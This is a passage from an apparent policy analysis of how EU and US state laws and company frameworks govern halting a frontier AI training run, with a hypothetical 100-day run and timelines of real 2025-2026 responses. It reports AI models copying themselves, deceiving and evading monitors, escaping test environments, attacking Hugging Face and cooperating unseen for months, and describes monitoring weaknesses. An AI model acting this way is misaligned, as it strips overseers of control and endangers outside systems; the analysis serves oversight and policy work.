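The main duties are in Article 55. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists them as assessing and mitigating systemic risks, evaluating models, reporting serious incidents and ensuring adequate cybersecurity. Article 55 sets no interval for evaluations during training.

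Interpretations differ on whether those duties bind a developer before release. The privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, reads the Act as regulating only models on the EU market, because Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude research and development before a model is placed there. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) that the provider must evaluate the model before first placing it on the market, which a developer could do just before release. The Commission takes a wider view in its 2025 guidelines for providers, which treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run.

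The wider view fits Article 52 better, since a duty to give notice that a condition *will* be met makes little sense if no duties apply before release. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the question.

### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has the duties in Article 55 and must show in some other way that it meets them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

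The Safety and Security chapter covers development. Signatories promise a full risk assessment before release and lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time, training computation or stage of development. These trigger points work like the companies' own assessment intervals and have the same weakness, because the code sets no number. A developer could make the end of training the run's only trigger point, though it would have to justify that choice in the framework it gives the Commission.

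The chapter also contains something close to a halt clause. A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or foreseeably soon won't be, it must take measures to make them acceptable before continuing. This is firmer than most of the companies' own texts when judged by the questions for halt clauses. It covers training as well as release, and the stop lasts until the developer finds the risk acceptable, so a written plan for safeguards wouldn't end it.

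However, the developer itself determines whether the risk is acceptable, using risk tiers it has defined. On day 41 its staff could reasonably continue training after concluding that a model able to copy itself poses an acceptable risk while it stays in a sealed environment under strong security. They would find it harder to justify letting the rest of the company use the new version that day.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $900 million, equal to the cost of leaving the example run's chips idle for 150 days. The Commission can also request information, evaluate a model, request mitigation measures, and have a provider restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A request for mitigation could conceivably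 cover training, but the Act doesn't mention stopping a run, and nobody has tested the question in court.

### The state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) became the model for New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026, but its rules on published frameworks and audits start only in 2028.

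Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a common regulatory model, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The definitions are nearly identical, but the laws differ in their deadlines, audits and powers to make further rules. The deadlines matter most when a model crosses a threshold in the middle of a training run.

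All three laws apply before release. They cover anyone who has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. California and New York also count the computation a developer intends to use, so the developer in the example run is covered from day 0. The Illinois definition doesn't mention intention, so it is slightly less clear whether the developer is covered during the first 29 days. All three states count computation from later fine-tuning and RL towards the total.

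The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The risk can come from developing or storing a model as well as from releasing it.

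This definition fits the test case better than several company frameworks do, since a model that breaks into servers and copies itself could meet both the second and third conditions. It excludes risks from information that is already publicly available, but only if that information comes "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk because a competitor's chatbot provides the same information, as Meta's framework may allow.

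But a catastrophic risk doesn't by itself require the developer to do anything on day 40. Each state requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it handles ten subjects, including capability thresholds (which the developer sets), mitigations, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The framework must cover how the developer reviews its assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", but not how it decides whether to continue training.

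| | Does it apply before release? | Does a dangerous capability trigger it? | Can an authority stop a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notification does; interpretations of the other duties differ | No; general ability does, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | No express power; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model on the market |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | Yes, through tiers the developer defines | No; the signatory must stop if it finds the risk unacceptable |
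| California, SB 53 | Yes | No; 10²⁶ operations and revenue do | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | No; same test as California | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | No; same test as California | No |

New York and Illinois have one rule that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the running costs. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, owners and three contact people, but not what the model can do. In New York, the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, even for a run that costs $6 million a day. The contact details may still help officials in an emergency.

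### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature explains in its findings that incident reports let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" and threaten the public. Yet a new capability isn't an incident under the law it passed. All three states define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- someone gains access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
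- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last can occur without anyone being harmed, and it doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. The 30 successful self-copies on day 41 happened in such an evaluation, so the developer would have no incident to report, despite having just discovered the kind of capability the findings describe.

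The odd log on day 55 is closer to a reportable incident. A coding agent that copies files to the wrong server may simply have made a mistake, but if staff find that it hid the copying from the monitoring system, they probably have an incident. California allows 15 days from discovery to report it, and the other two states allow 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) describes New York's rules on such points as a marked departure from California's. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

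The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts the 72-hour clock when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses only the second trigger. Because both laws include reasonable belief, a developer in either state can't postpone the deadline by delaying its own conclusion. It could do so under a framework whose clock starts only when the company "determines" something.

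If spies copy the weights on day 70 and nobody is hurt, none of the three states requires an incident report. A report made after a stolen model has injured someone comes too late to help prevent that injury. The EU code treats theft of weights as a serious breach and gives its signatories five days to report it.

### Day 40 under each law

The table below treats all the laws as fully in force, which will not be true before 2028. It assumes that the developer has signed the EU code, plans to release the model in Europe, and last reported on its internal use on day 0.

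| Event | European Union | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: training starts | Notify the Commission by day 14 | Have a published framework | Have a published framework and a disclosure statement |
| Day 41: nightly tests show a crossing | No separate notice; stop if the risk is unacceptable | No report; follow the published framework | No report; follow the published framework |
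| Day 41: staff start using the new version | Allowed if the risk is acceptable | Follow the framework's review for extensive internal use; send a summary of any risk assessment by about day 91 | The same, with any different schedule subject to the state's agreement |
| Day 55: staff find that a model deceived its monitors | Report if it amounts to a serious incident | Report by day 70 | Report by day 58 |
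| Day 70: thieves copy the weights; nobody is hurt | Report by day 75 | No incident report | No incident report |
| Day 100: public release | Full risk assessment before release | Publish a transparency report by the release | Publish a transparency report by the release |

The requirement in the internal-use row is weaker than it looks, because none of the states requires a developer to make a new assessment when a model changes. The developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. If staff assess the version of day 41, the state may receive the summary 50 days later, when nine-tenths of the run is over. If staff don't assess that version, the summary can omit it. A Californian developer may also choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing.

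State officials could learn of the crossing sooner from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they don't need to show that the company has broken a rule or breached its own framework.

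A protected tester could contact the attorney general on day 41. The law also requires an anonymous internal channel, but it is slow. The company must update the employee monthly and share the reports with its directors at least quarterly, so the first update might come on day 71 and the directors might hear nothing until after the run. SB 53 also lets a judge grant an injunction in some employee cases to prevent retaliation, but not to stop the training.

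### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the attorney general can sue for a penalty if it doesn't comply. New York and Illinois impose the same duty. If a framework promises to halt training, a state can penalise the company for breaking that promise, even though none of these laws contains a rule about halting.

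It is unknown how far courts would enforce these statutes. No court appears to have ruled on a developer's failure to follow its framework under SB 53, and the duties in the other two states have not started. A judge would have to decide how precise a promise must be for a company to be found to have broken it, and whether a table in an appendix counts as a promise.

Consider what the attorney general would have to prove about day 41 under three possible clauses.

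| Clause in the published framework | What would show a breach |
|---|---|
| "We will stop training within 24 hours of a confirmed alarm" | The test log and the time of the order |
| "We will stop training if we judge the risk unacceptable" | Evidence that the company had reached that judgement |
| "We will consider appropriate measures, which may include a pause" | Evidence that nobody considered anything |

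The first clause protects the public best but exposes the company to the most liability, so a lawyer who wants to limit that liability would recommend the third. SB 53 adds to this incentive because it excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith but makes no such exception for breaking the framework. An engineer's honest mistake about a firm deadline could therefore lead to a penalty, while a vague clause would almost never do so.

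Some provisions, however, could limit how vague a framework can be. New York requires the framework to describe the ten subjects "in detail", while California and Illinois require only a description of the developer's approach. A state official might argue that a framework full of "may" and "as appropriate" isn't detailed enough to comply. New York's new office for the law can also make rules and may consider further reporting requirements.

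From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit by an independent third party with no financial interest in the company. It was the first state to do so, according to Levi and colleagues. The auditor must examine internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework, and must report material departures from the law's requirements. An auditor could ask who had the power to stop the run on day 41. The answer would come late, since a 100-day run can start and finish between two audits, but the company would have to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

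All three states also allow a developer to make a material change to its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. If the developer confirms the crossing on day 41 and deletes its halt clause the same day, it might not have to publish the change until day 71, after another month of training. The statutes don't settle whether the published version binds the developer until it publishes a new one, though that seems the better reading of a law meant to create transparency.

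### OpenAI's two documents

A company can also keep its halt clause out of the document that the law requires it to follow. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

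OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to halt development at the Critical level. The legal document has three risk tiers in several areas, and the third tier for cyberattacks and for biological weapons closely resembles Critical. But under that document, OpenAI has to hold back only deployment, not training.

The scope is also narrower. The processes in the document apply to models that OpenAI has released, and "in some cases internally" when the risk is that a model could circumvent oversight. In the test case, the version that staff start using on day 41 might qualify, because a model that can copy itself to another server could escape oversight. A model that could coach a novice through making a weapon probably wouldn't qualify if only employees used it. The processes don't seem to cover a model that is still in training and has no users.

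OpenAI's framework may cover less than the law requires. SB 53 requires a developer's framework for its frontier models to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk of a model getting around oversight. The word "including" suggests that this risk is one example among several, whereas OpenAI treats it as the only one. The attorney general could therefore argue that OpenAI's framework is incomplete.

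The attorney general could also argue that SB 53 covers the Preparedness Framework. The law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which describes the older document well, and OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices. OpenAI could answer that the law requires only one framework and that it has clearly designated one. I think OpenAI has the stronger argument on compliance. It has less protection against a claim that it made misleading statements, since the ban on such statements about managing catastrophic risk isn't limited to the official framework. But the state would probably still have to show that the promise to halt was misleading when OpenAI made or repeated it, which is harder than showing that training continued.

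Much of the legal document describes OpenAI's practices without committing the company to them. OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations when a model's risks seem to have changed. It reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. That is the right response on day 41, but OpenAI doesn't commit to doing it again.

There are decent reasons for keeping two documents. The Preparedness Framework uses different definitions of risk and doesn't depend on a legal limit on computation, so it can cover a small model that the laws miss. A company that could be penalized for breaking any commitment in its safety policy might also stop publishing ambitious ones. But keeping the documents separate means that OpenAI's clearest duty to stop a training run is probably the one that the states can't directly enforce.

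### The size of the penalties

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The engrossed Illinois bill, an earlier version of that act, has the same limits as New York's. The example run costs $6 million a day, so $1 million covers four hours of it. A developer that expected only one penalty would save money by ignoring its halt clause.

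It is unclear from the statutes whether each day of forbidden training counts as a separate violation. If it does, the company would owe $1 million a day in California, still only a sixth of the cost of idle chips. But if it could put 90 percent of the chips to other use, a halt would cost about $600,000 a day and obeying would be cheaper. In New York the penalty could reach $3 million a day from the second day, five times that $600,000. These figures leave out the cost of delaying release and the damage to a company's reputation when a state sues it.

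New York's 2025 bill would originally have banned developers from releasing a model they found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act dropped the ban and cut the penalties to a tenth. Even the original ban covered only release, so it would not have stopped the example run on day 40.

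### Federal law

The United States had no comparable federal statute when Illinois acted. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Springfield Business Journal reported. According to IAPP, the White House had sought to limit state AI laws through an executive order that called for Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Such an order doesn't repeal state laws, but a court could still strike them down, or Congress could override them.

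The states have prepared for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. California and New York may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of their own incident-reporting rules, even if that standard is a guidance document rather than a statute. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if the substitute also required independent audits.

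A developer's duties may therefore change during a long training run. Until Congress legislates, a company's promise to the federal government to test or pause its models is voluntary, like the promises made at the Seoul summit. It becomes enforceable under the state laws only if the company writes it into the framework it has to follow.

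## How long real responses took in 2025 and 2026

Neither the three frameworks nor the laws set a deadline for deciding whether to stop a training run, so the best guide to how fast the developer in the test case would act is how fast real companies have acted. Since early 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded several times, either to a capability or to something a model did.

Companies announce release dates but rarely the date of the first test that worried them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published later tests of older checkpoints that would show when a model crossed the threshold, so the first part of the response time is unknown in every capability case below.

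### Precautions before release in 2025

Anthropic first applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of safeguards, to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu with the model's help, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution.

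The safeguards were ready on the day of release, so customers never had the model without them. But the response time started earlier, when an internal checkpoint first had the ability. The dates of the first alarm, the finding and the decision don't appear to be public.

Obsolete also found that Anthropic was less ready for the next threshold than it had promised. In 2023 the company committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, the level below. The policy in force at Opus 4's release gave capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. If a company hasn't worked out how to recognise the next level before a capability jump, it has to do so afterwards, which could delay its response.

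The clearest figure for determination comes from an earlier false alarm. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. He was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were preparing their own releases. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. These details are second-hand, from Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg report. Because the alarm came so close to launch, the model could have crossed the threshold weeks earlier if the fear had been justified.

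OpenAI had more warning before it released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. In June 2025, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and the company set out how it would strengthen safeguards and testing. It released ChatGPT agent in July and treated it as High as a precaution. About a month passed between the public warning and the first product under the new safeguards, but the engineering had presumably started earlier. If-then commitments should work this way when capability rises gradually, but this case provides little evidence of how they would work after a sudden jump.

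### Claude Mythos Preview

The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview came before internal use began on 24 February 2026. It is unclear whether the slower tests of weapons-related ability had finished by then. The date of the early signs of strong capability that led to the review is not public.

In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access for cybersecurity work through Project Glasswing, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. A safer version followed in June, 14 to 18 weeks after internal use began, depending on the day of release. This was the longest wait for safeguards in any of these cases.

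Amodei later wrote that by holding Mythos back, Anthropic had probably given up much of its lead of several months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary that quotes him, adds that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. If that is right, the restriction reduced the number of people with access but did not fully control who they were. The long wait applied only to general release. Staff used the model throughout, so the only evidence here of how quickly Anthropic can restrict a model internally is a single delay of one day.

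### Astra, from the first results to release

OpenAI's response to Astra is the best-documented case, and the closest to the crossing on day 40, because the model was still in development.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Days after the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| First days of August | Got evaluation results that indicated a large gain in coding and cybersecurity | A few days before |
| 6 August | Concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability | 0 |
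| 7 August | Announced this, paused Astra activities that fell short of stricter security controls, and extended monitoring | 1 |
| 18 August | Reported that many Astra workloads and its largest planned RL run were still on hold | 12 |
| 28 August | Restarted the large RL run | 22 |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical | 26 |
| 3 September | Began releasing it | 28 |

The first row relies on OpenAI's phrase "over the past few days", written on 7 August. A later OpenAI post dates the conclusion to 7 August instead of the night before, which makes little difference.

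OpenAI took a few days to decide that it couldn't rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, and another 26 days to decide that it had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes some of the evidence for the second finding. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

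Those checks are sensible, but if a company's halt clause requires a confirmed crossing, training can continue while staff carry them out. In the example run, waiting 26 days would add 26 percent of the run's total computation to a model that staff already suspected of crossing the threshold.

The decision, by contrast, took a day at most. But earlier that week, a member of OpenAI's technical staff had told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). People who have already accepted a slowdown will find it easier to order another restriction.

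The time needed for safeguards depended on their purpose. OpenAI needed 22 days before it was willing to restart the large run for future versions of Astra, and 28 days before it released Astra itself. Training mainly required work on isolation, network controls and monitoring, while release also required OpenAI to prevent customers from misusing the model. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring to catch requests that Astra did not refuse.

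On 1 September, OpenAI itself judged that these safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, so the company chose the date on which the last part of the response time ends. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to, which is a reason for caution. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security restrictions.

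### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Astra had no part in the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own models on 21 July (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). OpenAI staff later said the agents had been cooperating for months without employees knowing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could run code or reach the internet through tools, then decided job by job what could resume.

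OpenAI gave both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for release. The dates suggest that the incident came first. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause as something it had already done. If the pause was over by then, it began by 4 August, two days before the conclusion about Astra, so that formal finding can't have started it, though a worrying early result could still have contributed.

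The large run was probably on hold by then too, since OpenAI wrote that it held back larger runs "for longer" than the two weeks. If so, it was paused for at least 24 days, and the timetable's 22 days cover only the part after the finding. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source who believed the incident had started a broader change in how the companies thought about scaling safely. But OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face.

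The threshold alone had narrower effects. In response to the finding, OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for RL training and evaluations. It also put Astra work under the strictest security rules and paused the jobs that didn't meet them. The threshold may have prolonged the hold on the large run, but there is no way to tell by how many days.

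### What OpenAI paused, and what its clause required

OpenAI's framework calls for the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but its actual response was more selective.

| Work | August 2026 |
|---|---|
| RL training on the latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks |
| The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | On hold until 28 August |
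| Astra training and evaluations that fell short of the new security rules | Paused; a significant number still were on 18 August |
| Astra training and evaluations that met the rules | Continued |
| Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Continued, though OpenAI still held back some small experimental runs on 1 September |

On one reading, this was a breach. The clause refers to development in general, with no exception for secure environments. Forlini describes it as a commitment to pause model development once a model reached the threshold, but some of Astra's training continued. In its 7 August announcement, OpenAI described its controls as a way to ensure that "further development of this model happens safely and securely", which is hard to reconcile with halting development.

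On the other reading, OpenAI had to halt only the unsafe work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) supports this reading, because it summarised the duty at the Critical level as having sufficient safeguards during development. A training job that meets the stricter rules arguably satisfies that duty. OpenAI could also point out that it made the Critical finding on 1 September, and that its framework doesn't explicitly require a halt while staff are still investigating. The new security rules existed by September, so the condition that ends a halt may already have been met.

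Axios reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development "as required by the company's preparedness framework", which weakens the defence based on timing. If the framework required the slowdown because the model might be Critical, OpenAI was already applying the rules for that level, which require a halt.

I think that the selective pause falls short of the plain meaning of "halt further development" but that a breach would be hard to prove. To settle the question, an investigator would need to know when OpenAI adopted a complete standard for Critical models and which Astra jobs ran between 6 August and that date. OpenAI outlined its stricter controls on 7 August, and if that outline counted as the standard, the required halt lasted one day.

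The selective pause may not have been enough to protect the public. OpenAI restricted the jobs in which the model had tools and a network connection, which are the source of most of the danger from an unreleased model with strong hacking skills. But training makes a model more capable even in a perfectly sealed environment, so each new checkpoint is worth more to a thief. A full halt would also have prevented that growth in capability.

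### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

The same August announcement introduced a rule that is closer to an automatic stop than anything in the frameworks. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the alert goes immediately to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

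The process should therefore take about an hour after the system flags the problem. A job stops unless someone can show that it is safe, so an executive can't keep it running by asking for another test. In most of the frameworks, training continues until someone has enough evidence to stop it.

The rule covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation spent running models in the jobs it covers, and that this varies a lot between jobs. The $120 million estimate for the example run applied the overhead to the entire run, so it is probably too high.

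In the test case, the rule would help on day 55. If the monitors flagged the coding agent's file copying as a security violation, the run could stop within an hour, a week before anyone writes the memo. The rule would do nothing on day 41, because the self-copies in the nightly test crossed no boundary. The rule covers only what a model does, so a company that relies on it alone has no rule for a dangerous ability the model hasn't yet used.

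Response time also depends on whether monitors detect the problem. Safety evaluators at METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

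Even an imperfect time limit could have shortened some earlier incidents. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic's October filing describes four models that reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had already disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations, which it learned by reviewing 141,000 past evaluation runs. An alert during those sessions would have been far more useful than a thorough review afterwards.

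### OpenAI's September pause

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused RL training and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

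That puts the start of the pause at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which would mean OpenAI waited 18 days before pausing. It seems more likely that this date is a typo for 20 September, in which case OpenAI decided to pause on the day of the incident.

This halt was shorter than the August hold on the large run but covered more. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found misconfigured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the problems and barred internet access for frontier training. The public learned only on 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier.

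The incident also casts doubt on the 22-day figure for Astra. About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large run under stronger controls, a research model got past its controls. OpenAI hasn't publicly established that the large run and the research model used the same environment, so the August safeguards may have been adequate for the large run. But if OpenAI's research as a whole lacked adequate safeguards until the repairs of 1 October, the response took 56 days from the conclusion about Astra.

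Before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI had also paused a model because of its behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI suspended access and built new evaluations from those failures. OpenAI discovered the failures late, and the time from first internal use to suspension would be a useful measurement.

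### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company wanted better protection for its weights and better alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Amodei called the decision proactive and said it was not prompted by a security incident or a credible concern about one.

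Five weeks earlier, in the filing of 26 October, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month to pretraining a new base model. Tech Trenches treats this and the six-week delay as the same, probably correctly. Both affected pretraining of a new frontier model, both were attributed to protecting the weights, and "more than a month" fits six weeks. The filing's wording also fits a recent decision to postpone a November start.

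Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed this, and the accounts differ. The filing reportedly gives theft of weights and intellectual property as the reason, while the essay adds alignment. NDTV, carrying a Reuters report, also presents the delay in October as a pause in training that had already happened, but there was nothing yet to pause if the run was not due until November. Until Anthropic clarifies, it is safer to count one delay of at least six weeks than to add the two together.

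Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts, which is a fair criticism of the delay as evidence. But Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement to investors in the filing would carry legal risk. Whether the six weeks improve safety depends on how Anthropic uses them. Eadicicco reports that the company is moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and setting up new computing systems to protect the model weights.

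No model crossed a threshold here, so none of the four parts of response time applies. The delay comes before day 0 of a run, when a developer can still choose the start date. It can't replace a response on day 41, but security work done in those weeks could shorten that response.

### Capability, conduct and precaution

| Case | Detection | Determination | Decision | Safeguards in place | What prompted it |
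|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Unknown | Almost a week | Unknown | None needed | Suspected capability |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Ready at release; duration unknown | Capability, as a precaution |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Ready at release, about a month after a public warning | Capability, as a precaution |
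| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 14 to 18 weeks from internal use to general release | Capability |
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Months for the agents' cooperation | Unknown | Immediate, by OpenAI's account | Several weeks; end unknown | Conduct |
| Astra, August 2026 | Unknown | A few days, then 26 more to confirm | A day or less | 22 days for the large run, 28 for release | Capability, mixed with conduct |
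| OpenAI's September pause | Unknown | Unknown | Probably the same day | 11 days | Conduct |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No crossing | No crossing | Unknown | At least six weeks planned | Precaution |

The broadest halts followed incidents. OpenAI stopped its frontier RL training after a model reached the internet, while the finding that Astra might be Critical led to a narrower pause. Anthropic also paused cybersecurity evaluations and riskier RL environments after incidents. Developers can act more easily on an incident than on a test score because nobody has to argue about whether it could happen, but commitments based on capability thresholds are supposed to work before an incident.

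Anthropic's position in August shows how poorly tests can detect a jump in capability. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that its most capable models didn't need one as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Yet in its risk report, Anthropic was less confident about an internal model, called Model 2, than it had been in earlier reports. Its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) explains. Anthropic may have been right that no pause was needed, but a jump in Model 2's abilities could have gone unnoticed.

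The table probably makes the companies look better than they were, because it includes only responses that they or journalists made public. A developer that noticed a crossing and carried on would not appear in it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the 2026 pauses in an interview with Fortune (2026) but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The varying lengths of the halts support his point, because nobody could have predicted from the frameworks that one would last 11 days and another at least 22.

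With that caution, an organiser can use the figures to set realistic times for the test case. Suppose the developer can't rule out a crossing on day 41, orders a full halt on day 42 and resumes on day 63, matching the 22 days OpenAI needed for its large run. Training then ends on day 121, and if the rival keeps working, a lead of 60 days shrinks to 39. With an 11-day halt like the one in September, training resumes on day 53 and ends on day 111. If the safeguards for release take as long as those for Mythos, counted from the first internal use on day 41, the developer releases the model to the public between day 138 and day 167.

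Both companies had a head start that the developer in the test case may lack. OpenAI was already rebuilding its security when it got the Astra results, and Anthropic had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. A developer that starts on day 41 will probably need longer.

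## What outside analysts concluded about response times

Most of the dates in those cases come from the companies themselves. Outside analysts have less reason to make a company look fast, but most have had to work from published documents. These can show whether a company promises to look for a dangerous capability and act on it, but not how many days the company would take.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

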